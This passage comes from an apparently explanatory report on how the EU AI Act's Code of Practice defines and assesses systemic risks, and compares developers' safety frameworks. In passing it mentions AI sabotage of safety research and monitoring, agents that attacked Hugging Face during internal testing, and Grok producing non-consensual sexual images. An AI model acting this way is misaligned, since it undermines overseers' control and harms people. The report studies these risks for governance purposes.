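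Others are better placed to notice, but they have few duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that deploy agents control the tools and permissions, yet the Act requires comparatively little of them even when their systems count as high-risk. Toolmakers often fall outside the Act's main categories.

The usual safeguards also work less well on agents. A filter can block a request for help with a break-in, but an agent might receive separate requests to list a firm's employees, find out which software they use and draft an email from their IT department. Each request could come from an honest user, and only the sequence suggests an attack. Limiting access to trusted customers helps at the start, but as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it gives the provider no control over what those customers build.

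The Code lists the level of human oversight as a source of risk but says little about how to maintain it. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise it for not discussing measures such as emergency stops for agents, although they accept that these have limits. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic stop, which is hard for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations. Restoring an earlier state does not help if the agent has already sent money or published data. The Code suggests identification for AI agents and tools for monitoring incidents, but leaves providers free to choose other safeguards.

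A model trained with less than 10^25 operations, the threshold for presuming systemic risk, could become much more dangerous when given new tools inside a well-designed agent. Its provider would still have none of the duties in Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. Laws in California and New York avoid part of this problem by basing the duties on the developer instead of the model. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that those laws apply only to large developers, so they might not cover a highly capable agent from a small company.

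## How does a provider decide that a risk outside the four is systemic?

The provider decides for itself, using the three-step process in Measure 2.1, point (1), of the safety chapter. The provider lists risks that might be systemic, analyses them, and identifies those that are. The chapter lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk and six contributing ones, but sets no weights or thresholds. OpenAI's public account of its process names only the four risks that every signatory must assess.

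The process matters most for harms that a model can cause but that may not fit any of the four specified risks, such as biased decisions or unlawful conduct by an agent.

### Compiling the list

The provider starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on about a dozen examples, most of which concern rights, security or harmful content. The examples include public mental health, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-human beings, economic security, and concentration of power.

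A risk belongs on the list if it "could stem from the model and be systemic", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute edition. A provider therefore cannot leave out a risk just because nobody has proved the harm yet.

The provider has to take three kinds of information into account:

1. Information that is not tied to one model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public.
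2. Information about the model and similar models, including what the provider has learned from monitoring released models and from serious incidents and near misses.
3. Relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of independent experts set up under the Act, or from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

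For a harm that develops over months of use, monitoring is likely to be the best source of evidence. A signatory that runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model as part of that product. It might collect feedback from users, offer an anonymous reporting channel, or analyse conversation logs while protecting privacy. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs, on 17 July 2026 that analysing real-world use complements tests before release.

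The chapter is vague about how thoroughly a provider must research a risk. Under Measure 3.1, the breadth and depth of a search should be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but at this stage the provider does not know whether the risk is systemic. The measure was evidently designed for the later analysis of risks already identified. A provider could interview hundreds of security experts about one risk and run a single literature search on another, and argue that both efforts were appropriate.

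### The nine characteristics

In the second step, the provider analyses the relevant characteristics of each listed risk, such as its sources and nature. Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics of a risk's nature into two groups.

| Characteristic | Group | What the provider has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Does the risk come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models? |
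| Significant impact on the Union market | Essential | Would the effect on the EU's market be significant? |
| Propagation at scale | Essential | Could the impact spread widely across the value chain, from the developer to other companies and users? |
| Capability-dependent | Contributing | Does the risk grow as models improve, or might it emerge only at the frontier? |
| Reach-dependent | Contributing | Does the risk grow as the model's reach grows? |
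| High velocity | Contributing | Could the harm happen faster than anyone can respond? |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | Could it trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction? |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Would repairing the damage take extraordinary effort, money or time? |
| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | Could a few people or events cause disproportionate harm? |

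In the third step, the provider identifies the systemic risks "based on" this analysis. The measure contains no further instruction.

The word "essential" suggests that a systemic risk must have all three characteristics in the first group, each of which refers back to the Act's definition in Article 3(65). The role of the six contributing characteristics is less clear. They cannot change the result if the three essential ones are enough by themselves, and if more is needed, the appendix does not say how many contributing characteristics a risk must have. A reasonable approach is to use them to settle doubtful cases. For instance, if it is unclear whether an impact would be significant, permanent damage is a reason to treat it as significant.

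Under Recital 9 of the chapter, signatories should interpret the appendix in good faith in cases of doubt, considering the probability and severity of harm. This rules out the most obvious evasions, but two honest companies could still examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is systemic.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the final process in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* because it no longer separates "selected" from "other" risks or treats fundamental rights as secondary. This is only partly right, because the four specified risks are still listed separately and are always included in the assessment. ALLAI objects that the chapter largely leaves providers to identify risks and set thresholds.

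Measure 2.1 relies on developers to assess their own models, but it gives them no equivalent of the rates that tax law gives taxpayers for calculating what they owe. A defender of the process could answer that the developer knows most about its model and that self-assessment is common in regulation. The main safeguard is that the developer must keep track of key decisions in the assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A company that removes a risk from its list should therefore be able to explain why.

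### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot on a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and some users become emotionally dependent on it. They turn to it for comfort so often that they withdraw from friends, lose sleep or put off seeing a doctor, and they find it hard to stop. The Code mentions public mental health as an example of an area at risk, but not emotional dependence.

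A model that talks fluently about personal problems could plausibly encourage dependence, so the company should first put that risk on its list. It should then look for research on heavy users, examine its own data and check its incident records. Under the Code, serious harm to a person's mental health is a serious incident. A signatory that suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused such harm must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. These reports inform the next assessment.

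The company next has to consider whether the impact on the Union market is significant. Assume that the chatbot has 50 million users in the EU and that 2 in every 1,000 become dependent enough to suffer serious harm. That makes 100,000 people. If each of them loses ten working days a year, and a working day is worth €200, the cost is €200 million. (All these figures are invented. They show how the decision works and are no guide to how common dependence is.)

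The company could call €200 million significant, or it could call it insignificant compared with an EU economy worth many trillions. The first answer seems better, because 100,000 seriously harmed people would count as a major public health problem in most contexts. It is also the natural answer if the Union market includes the rights and interests that EU law protects as well as commerce. But no threshold in the Code rules out the second answer.

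Propagation at scale is easier to establish. If other companies can build companion apps on the same model, its tendency to encourage attachment would appear in their products too. Even if the developer's own app is the only one, harm that goes directly from developer to user still spreads across the value chain, because users are part of the chain in the ordinary sense of the term. A single change to the model can affect millions of them at once.

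The contributing characteristics give a mixed picture:

- The risk clearly depends on reach, because more users mean more people who might become dependent.
- It is slow for each person but could be fast for the population, if an update made the chatbot much more flattering overnight.
- It could compound, because an isolated person who trusts a chatbot may be easier to manipulate through it.
- Many people might recover once they used the chatbot less, but some of the damage, such as a broken marriage, could be permanent.
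- It is asymmetric in the sense that a few design decisions at one company could affect millions of users, though not in the sense that a few attackers could cause it.
- Whether it grows with the model's capabilities is unclear.

### Where the answer turns on "specific"

The last uncertainty relates to the first essential characteristic, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters adopted the capability reading of the Act, under which the company has to show what the advanced capabilities contribute to the risk. Under the model reading, it would be enough that the law covers the company's model and the harm is large.

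An advanced model might be a more absorbing companion because it can follow a long and complicated conversation, speak in a natural voice and respond to subtle signs of emotion. But the same skills might help it notice that a user is in trouble and encourage them to call a friend. Much of a user's attachment might also come from features of the product around the model, such as a stored memory of past conversations, an invented personality, or messages that invite the user back, all of which a company could add to an older or smaller model.

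To find out, the company could randomly assign willing adults to the same app with either its new model or an older one, and follow them for several months. It could measure how long they talk to the chatbot, how much they see other people and how hard they find it to stop. Under the invented figures above, the results would lead to very different decisions:

| Dependent users per 1,000, new model | Dependent users per 1,000, older model | EU users | People harmed with the new model | Harm added by the new model |
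|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 million | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 million | 100,000 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 100 million | 200,000 | None |

In the first row, most of the harm comes from the new model's greater capabilities, so the company should treat it as a systemic risk. In the second row, it could conclude that the risk is not specific and stop. In the third row, twice as many people suffer, but the legal answer is the same as in the second, because the additional harm comes only from reach.

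The wording of Appendix 1.2 supports an even stricter test. It lists "capability-dependent" as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential characteristic of being specific to high-impact capabilities. If a risk were specific whenever it was higher for more advanced models, the contributing characteristic would add almost nothing, so the drafters must have meant something more demanding by "specific". Perhaps they meant that the advanced capabilities must account for a substantial part of the risk, while any increase at all would make it capability-dependent. The first row would pass that test too, but it would fail if the rates were 2 in 1,000 and 1.9 in 1,000, because the new model would then add only 5,000 cases.

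The minor role of reach is hard to reconcile with the chapter's precautionary principle, under which signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. Adoption rates largely reflect reach, so a signatory that followed this principle would at least have to consider how many people will rely on chatbots in a few years, even if today's numbers seem manageable.

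Because providers compare a model with older ones, a risk may stop being systemic in the Code's sense once the capability behind it is no longer confined to the frontier. Suppose that at first only three companies can offer conversation natural enough to make a model much more absorbing. A year or two later, dozens of cheaper models can do the same. A company could then drop the risk from its list when the problem is most widespread, even though users are no less dependent than before.

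As with biased hiring tools, the answer also depends on the baseline. If older models were so dull that hardly anyone became attached to them, the relevant comparison is with people who have no AI companion, and nearly all of the 100,000 cases count.

Emotional dependence is probably best treated as systemic to the extent that advanced models make it substantially worse, and a company can't exclude it without checking whether they do. A company with no evidence either way should keep the risk on its list of systemic risks for now. The precautionary principle supports this, although it is worded for risks already known to be systemic.

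Part of the problem might also fall under the harmful manipulation entry. If a company designed a companion to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving, so that they would keep paying, it would be using the model to strategically distort their behaviour. If it did this to millions of people, a provider assessing manipulation should cover the practice without having to decide whether dependence is a separate systemic risk. But the entry would not cover attachment that nobody intended.

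### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is another of the Code's examples. In one version of the risk, a company or government uses AI to do work that once required thousands of people to cooperate, such as research, administration or surveillance. A small group could then gain control without many others agreeing.

This risk passes the specificity test more easily than emotional dependence does. A model that makes frequent mistakes cannot replace a skilled workforce, so the risk depends on capabilities near the frontier. The effect on the Union market could also be significant even in a narrow economic sense, for instance if one company came to control a service that most European businesses needed.

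The third essential characteristic, propagation across the value chain, is hard to apply to a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to outcompete everyone else. Such a company would gain power because the model did not spread, so a strict reading excludes this case. However, the wording requires the impact to spread, not the model, and customers, suppliers and competitors might all feel the effects of the company's dominance. This argument is indirect, and a company that wanted to avoid the question could easily reject it.

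Concentration of power fits the contributing characteristics well. The risk grows with capability, a few people can cause it, and it may be very hard to reverse, because those who hold power can obstruct attempts to limit it. It would have a good claim to be systemic if six contributing characteristics could make up for a doubtful essential one, but the Code does not settle whether they can.

Safeguards against other risks can worsen the risk of concentrated power. A provider might limit a dangerous model to its own staff and a few vetted partners, which reduces the chance of misuse but leaves the model's benefits with a small group. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, notes that letting outside users apply a model's AI research abilities, even extensively, may help to address the risk of concentrated power.

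Providers also have a conflict of interest. For emotional dependence, a provider has to judge how its product affects other people, but for concentration of power, it may have to judge whether its own success endangers society. Few companies would conclude that it does, so leaving the decision to the provider is hardest to defend for this risk. Even if the AI Office published evidence on the subject, signatories could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

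### Has any signatory named a fifth risk?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It states that the company's definition of systemic risk "currently" addresses four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The word "currently" leaves room for additions, but OpenAI names none.

OpenAI's approach to identifying risks makes it unlikely to add a risk like emotional dependence to the specified four. OpenAI evaluates "whether frontier capabilities create a risk of severe harm", whereas Measure 2.1 begins with types of harm and considers capabilities afterwards. A company that starts with what its newest model can do is more likely to think of hacking than of a harm that comes from millions of ordinary conversations.

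As an example of scale, the summary also counts as systemic those risks in which a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or at least a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses the same framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and combines that law's catastrophic risks with the EU's systemic risks in one term. Emotional dependence would hardly ever meet the example, because it harms people one at a time. If it contributed to 500 deaths across Europe in a year, no single incident would account for more than a few of them. OpenAI introduces the example with "including", so its definition does not exclude such a risk, but the example directs attention to sudden disasters.

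The absence of a fifth category is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not identified one. A signatory's full framework must contain criteria for deciding whether each identified systemic risk is acceptable, so an additional risk would normally appear there. The public version is weaker evidence because a signatory can publish a summary with sensitive information removed, and must publish that only where it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office receives the full text, so it might know of a risk that the public does not.

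In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework that covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. The Code does not list AI sabotage among its four specified risks, but it probably falls under loss of control, because a model that secretly undermines its developer's safety research or monitoring is resisting human control. METR's example framework also places sabotage under loss of control.

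The framework is also not clear evidence of how Anthropic applies Measure 2.1. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes it as the company's framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and says separately that the company works to identify a wide spectrum of potential risks. A company can study a harm closely without classifying it as systemic under the Code.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term the Act also uses, and complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices. Google could therefore deal with emotional dependence through those other practices and leave it out of the framework.

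OpenAI and Anthropic thus provide no clear example of a fifth systemic risk, though two companies cannot stand for all the signatories.

Outsiders would learn more if companies published the risks they considered and rejected. METR's template includes a promise to describe in model cards, the public documents that accompany a model, which risks the developer considered and why it included or excluded each one. A company that followed the template and decided that emotional dependence was not a systemic risk would have to publish its reasons. But METR's list of example risks, which a company might copy, includes concentration of power and leaves out public mental health.

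## Do the four named risks narrow the Act's definition?

The four named risks do not legally narrow the Act's definition, because signatories must also look for every other systemic risk. But the list probably narrows what companies work on in practice, because a company can stop assessing an unlisted risk as soon as it concludes that the risk is not systemic.

### Recital 110 compared with the four entries

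Comparing the four entries with the Act's own examples of systemic risk in Recital 110 shows how much the entries leave to each provider. The Code does not make this comparison, so the answers in the table are judgements based on the wording of both texts.

| Example in Recital 110 | Do the four entries cover it? | Relevant entry | What the provider has to identify for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | Partly | CBRN, for accidents with such materials | A bridge that collapses because of a model's faulty calculation |
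| Disruption of critical sectors | Partly | Cyber offence, for attacks | Hospitals that stop working because their shared model fails |
| Serious consequences for public health and safety | Partly | CBRN | Wrong medical advice to millions of people |
| Harm to democratic processes | Partly | Harmful manipulation | Wrong election dates given by mistake |
| Harm to public and economic security | Partly | CBRN and cyber offence | Sudden mass unemployment |
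| Illegal, false or discriminatory content | Partly | Harmful manipulation, for strategic falsehoods | Sexual images of real people, hateful text |
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Blackmail with fake images |
| Problems of control | Yes | Loss of control | Little |
| CBRN risks | Yes | CBRN | Little |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Cyber offence | Little, since small attacks are rarely systemic |
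| Interaction and tool use | Partly | Loss of control and cyber offence | Obedient trading agents that crash a market together |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Yes | Loss of control | AI research that people still direct |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | No | None | Biased hiring or lending |
| Disinformation | Yes | Harmful manipulation | Campaigns against one small community |
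| Harm to privacy | No | None | Leaks of personal data |
| A chain reaction affecting a city, field or community | Partly | Whichever entry covers the first event | A chain that starts with an ordinary error |

The first six examples are outcomes, while the Code's entries mostly describe how harm comes about, so they match only partially. For example, if a faulty update stopped a model that a third of Europe's hospitals relied on, the failure would disrupt a critical sector without any attack, manipulation or loss of control.

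Hacker and colleagues treat dependence on one model as a systemic risk of its own. They also describe a harder case, in which several institutions use different models trained on similar data and all the models fail in the same way. Each provider assesses only the risks from its own model, so such a failure could escape notice even if every provider followed the Code. The appendix does list interaction with other AI systems as a source of risk, which should at least prompt providers to consider shared failures.

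All five full matches come from the part of the recital on concerns identified in international approaches. This fits the introduction to the list, which says the drafters took those approaches into account. But bias and privacy come from the same part, so that explanation does not account for their absence.

The four named risks only partly cover tool use, but providers cannot ignore it. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk, and that providers must consider how people use the model in agents.

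The Code's first step also goes beyond Recital 110. Signatories compiling their list of possible risks must consider the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power, none of which the recital mentions. Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental damage qualifies as systemic because advanced models, especially those that "reason" at length before answering, use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. This fits the capability reading better than their argument about discrimination does, since the harm grows with the size of the model. But the energy use comes from the computation behind a model, not from what the model can do, so a provider could fairly object that an inefficient model with mediocre capabilities would cause the same damage.

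### Other ways to divide the same risks

The drafters were not the only people to reduce the recital to four risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would reduce four risks taken from the Act:

- disruption of critical sectors;
- negative effects on democratic processes;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
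- harmful bias and discrimination.

Only the third closely matches an entry in the Code. Democratic processes overlap with manipulation, and critical sectors overlap with cyber offence. The survey had no category for loss of control, although AI safety specialists were among the experts. It also gave bias equal standing with weapons.

Because the researchers chose the categories, the survey does not show that experts consider bias more serious than loss of control. It is better evidence on whether developers can do anything about bias. For each of the four risks, at least 70% of the experts agreed that a risk assessment before release would be effective, and at least 62% said the same of an outside audit. These figures are for measures that the law requires and competent regulators oversee. Only 7.9% of the sample came from industry, although it was developers who had argued that bias depends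 on how others deploy a model.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk from 86 documents, selected from 1,781. Eight of the categories, such as the economy, the environment and discrimination, have no entry of their own among the Code's four risks. Control, security and warfare correspond fairly well to loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN, although "security" also includes arms races and geopolitical instability. Democracy and information overlap with manipulation.

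However, this taxonomy lists the risks that academics have discussed, whether or not they are plausible. Some of its categories also cannot be tested in a model. "Governance", for example, is the risk that regulation fails because AI is complex and changes quickly. A shorter list is therefore defensible, but neither study suggests that these four risks are the obvious choices.

### What changes when a risk is on the list

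Listing a risk has two direct effects. The provider cannot decide that the risk is not systemic, and it must define risk tiers. Most of the other work is the same for any risk that the provider identifies as systemic.

| | Specified risk | Other risk identified as systemic | Risk considered but judged not systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it enters the assessment | Automatically | Through the provider's own analysis | It does not |
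| Scenarios, model tests and an estimate of harm | Required | Required | Not required |
| Tests by outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Risk tiers | Always | Unless tiers are unsuitable | Not required |
| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Required | Only if the risk has tiers | Not required |
| Mitigation if the risk is unacceptable | Required | Required | Not required |
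| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Required | Required |

Under Measure 4.1, tiers are the default for every systemic risk. A provider can use other criteria only if the risk is not one of the four specified risks and tiers do not suit it.

The risk of discrimination, for example, might need criteria other than capability levels. Suppose a provider decides that this risk is systemic and gives the model 10,000 pairs of fictional job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. The provider could treat the risk as acceptable if the rejection rates of the two groups differ by no more than one percentage point. This difference measures a tendency of the model. A more capable model would not necessarily discriminate more, so capability levels would be a poor way to judge the risk.

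A provider that finds tiers equally awkward for manipulation still has to define some level of persuasive ability, even if that level is a poor measure of the harm to an election.

The exemption from tiers also reduces the planning required. For each tier, the provider's safety framework must describe in advance the safeguards that a model reaching it will need. Providers need neither this plan nor the forecast for a risk with only a pass mark. If a model failed the discrimination test shortly before launch, its provider might have no response prepared.

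These differences are small compared with the difference between the second and third columns. A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk has nearly as much to do as it would for a specified risk. If it decides that discrimination is not systemic, it has to do almost none of that work.

### Lighter duties for models that add no risk

Even for the four specified risks, a provider can avoid part of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Appendix 2 applies this test to each risk separately, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

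The provider first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and whose report the AI Office has received, or any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In either case, the provider must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

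The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The provider may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

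Suppose a company has fully assessed its flagship model and then releases a smaller version. The flagship scores 70 on a hacking benchmark and 60 on a biology benchmark, and the smaller model scores 55 and 48. If the other conditions hold, the company does not need to have outside evaluators test the smaller model for those two risks, or to give them free access to do so after release. But if it has trained the smaller model to be better at selling, it may still need outside tests for manipulation.

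A company can skip the six-monthly update of its report on a leading model if the model is similarly safe or safer for each systemic risk the company has identified. This exemption could slightly discourage a company from naming a fifth risk, because each added risk is one more comparison that the model has to pass.

The third condition is also easier to meet for a tendency that nobody has measured. A provider that has never tested its smaller model for bias, for example, knows of no difference in bias. The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, but the benchmarks that Appendix 2 requires measure only capabilities.

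A provider loses this relief if the reference model stops qualifying as safe. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped. The relief is of little use for a new flagship, which normally scores higher than any earlier model.

### What the list cannot do in law

The Code cannot reduce the duties in Article 55. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the negotiators object that only legislators may set essential rules, and they cite settled case law. A voluntary code has even less authority to change such rules.

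The drafters accepted this by making Article 3(65) a guide to Appendix 1 in cases of doubt. The glossary in the European Commission's text of the chapter goes further by giving the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation of the Code. A company therefore could not argue that "systemic risk" now means only the four named risks.

If the Code narrows the Act, it does so through the first essential characteristic in Appendix 1.2, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. On the capability reading, this requirement only repeats the Act. On the model reading, a signatory could exclude a biased model's effects because older models are just as biased, and so comply with the Code but not with Article 55. Adding discrimination to the list would solve the problem for discrimination, but the same test would still apply to every other unlisted risk.

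The list might even be wider than a strict version of that test would allow, since it includes weapons and manipulation, and less advanced models can contribute to both. Comparing levels of risk, as Hacker and colleagues propose, would explain why weapons belong on the list. But if a difference of degree is enough for weapons, it should also be enough for bias, provided someone shows that advanced models are significantly worse.

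The answer for unlisted risks also depends on what "most advanced" means in the definition of high-impact capabilities. On a dynamic reading, it means whichever models are leading at the time, such as the top five in a ranking. On a static reading, it means a level fixed at some date, such as August 2024, when the Act entered into force, perhaps with small adjustments later.

The static reading is attractive because a model's status doesn't change when rivals overtake it. An overtaken model may even become less safe, if its developer stops maintaining it. The dynamic reading would also give the compute threshold little effect, because a model could cross 10^25 operations and its provider could immediately show that it trails the leaders.

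But the Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level of capability, and providers' right to contest their classification makes sense only if some models above the threshold are not among the most advanced. The dynamic reading therefore seems to describe current law better, despite its drawbacks.

For the four specified risks, the choice of reading affects only which models the law covers. The provider of a covered model has to assess cyber offence even if many other models are equally good at hacking. On the dynamic reading, an unlisted risk can stop counting as systemic once ordinary models have the same capabilities, so the difference between listed and unlisted risks grows as capabilities spread.

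Hacker and colleagues would change the Act so that one rule defines systemic risk and another decides which companies have duties. The second rule could use computing power, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Policymakers could then still limit the duties to a few developers without having to claim that older models pose no systemic risks.

Other scholars focus on the uncertainty itself. Carey argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law, instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible legal category. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* presents a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who asked before the Code was final whether providers might exploit the ambiguity. He finds it confusing that the definition uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact". The final Code removes much of the opportunity to exploit this ambiguity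 for the four specified risks, because a provider cannot argue that they are not systemic, but his question still applies to all other risks.

The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, a scholarly guide to these provisions, began publication in April 2026 with its commentary on the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 51 to 56. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The contributors set out the best arguments on each side and say which they favour, if any. This approach suits Article 3(65) because no court has yet had to choose between the readings of it.

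### Where companies put their effort

A company that calls an unlisted risk systemic creates a lot of work for itself. Suppose a full assessment takes 100 person-days and an analysis that ends with "not systemic" takes five. The company then does 95 fewer person-days of work if it concludes that the risk is not systemic. It cannot avoid the full assessment for cyber offence, which is a specified risk, so a busy safety team will naturally attend to the specified risks first.

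In its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face predicted that work on the listed categories would leave risks with better recent evidence short of resources. It also warned that developers would handle those risks badly if they looked only at the model and ignored how people used it. The prediction is plausible, but it came before any company had applied the Code.

Harms like the one Hacker and colleagues describe could be missed. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. xAI has signed the safety chapter, so it has to consider such images when it lists possible risks. But image models well behind the frontier can also "undress" people in photographs, and xAI could conclude from this that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. That conclusion would be weak if Grok made such images much easier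 to produce or more convincing. The Code initially leaves that comparison to xAI.

Published safety frameworks offer some support for the prediction. OpenAI's summary names only the four specified risks, and Anthropic's compliance framework adds no clear fifth. But the drafters based the Code partly on companies' existing frameworks, so the companies might have concentrated on much the same risks without the list. To show that the list changed companies' behaviour, researchers would have to compare their work on unlisted risks before and after July 2025.

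The AI Office has better evidence than the public, which sees at most a summary with high-level results. Before a release, each signatory must normally send the Office a report that describes how the company looked for risks beyond the four and what it found. The report also covers the access and resources that the evaluation teams received, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The Office could use this information to see whether a company spent far more time on hacking than on discrimination.

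## How closely do developers' own safety frameworks match the list?

Developers' safety frameworks agree with the Code's list mainly on weapons and cyber-attacks. They divide loss of control in different ways, and most leave out manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework with the company's own categories and a compliance document that follows the Code's four entries much more closely.

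### The main frameworks compared

Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. These thresholds serve roughly the same purpose as the Code's risk tiers.

The frameworks differ in age. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the 2025 versions of the frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind issued a newer edition in 2026. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks date from February 2025. Mistral AI was not among the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared in 2025.

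Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so the older rows in the table may be out of date. Anthropic lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July.

| Developer and edition | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Tracked, but outside the Code's four entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Biological and chemical": thresholds. Nuclear and radiological: research only | "Cybersecurity": thresholds | "AI self-improvement": thresholds. Autonomy: research only | Not tracked | Faster AI research that people still direct |
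| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons: thresholds | No threshold | "Misaligned AI systems" and "automated R&D": thresholds | Not tracked | Automated research in fields such as energy and robotics |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "CBRN": threshold | "Cyber": threshold | Machine-learning research: thresholds. Misalignment: exploratory | "Harmful manipulation": threshold | Faster AI research that people still direct |
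| Meta, July 2025 | Chemical and biological: thresholds | "Cybersecurity": thresholds | Not tracked | Not tracked | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "CBRN weapons": thresholds | "Offensive cyberoperations": thresholds | "Advanced autonomy": thresholds | Not tracked | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Part of "malicious use": limit on harmful answers | Part of "malicious use": benchmark tests | "Loss of control": limit on dishonest answers | Not tracked | None |
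| Mistral AI | None published in 2025 | None published in 2025 | None published in 2025 | None published in 2025 | None published in 2025 |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "CBRN weapons proliferation": threshold | "Offensive cyber operations": threshold | "Automated AI R&D": threshold | Not tracked | None |

All seven published frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, and only Anthropic's main framework has no cyber category. That gap is surprising because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company cites Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, as evidence that catastrophic risks are real.

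A company may still study a risk that its framework leaves out. Anthropic, for example, studies cybersecurity, discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside its main policy. But without a threshold, a company has not committed itself in advance to act at any particular level.

Mistral has signed the Code, so it must assess all four risks for any model it offers that has systemic risk. It does not have to publish its framework in full, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence about how it handles these risks.

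### Why two companies keep two documents

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Code and California's SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it applies regardless of how much computation was used to train a model.

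The compliance document applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. These cases matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal training and testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophes such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyber-attack that shut down hospitals in three countries could be a systemic risk under the AI Act without reaching that level. Anthropic keeps the policy focused on the risks it considers most important and handles other legal requirements in separate documents.

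When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, its summary of the risks the framework covers did not mention harmful manipulation. The company's July 2026 description does, either because Anthropic revised the framework or because the first summary was incomplete.

The voluntary and compliance documents can also lead to different decisions. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not promise to do so if its competitors don't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's unconditional commitment at this threshold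 is to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring.

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks from its own model acceptable, whatever its competitors do. A company could therefore keep every unconditional promise in such a policy and still breach the Code.

### CBRN often means biology and chemistry

The Code's list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set thresholds for only the first two in their main frameworks. OpenAI's compliance document uses the Code's wording for all four, but its two upper tiers describe only chemical and biological threats.

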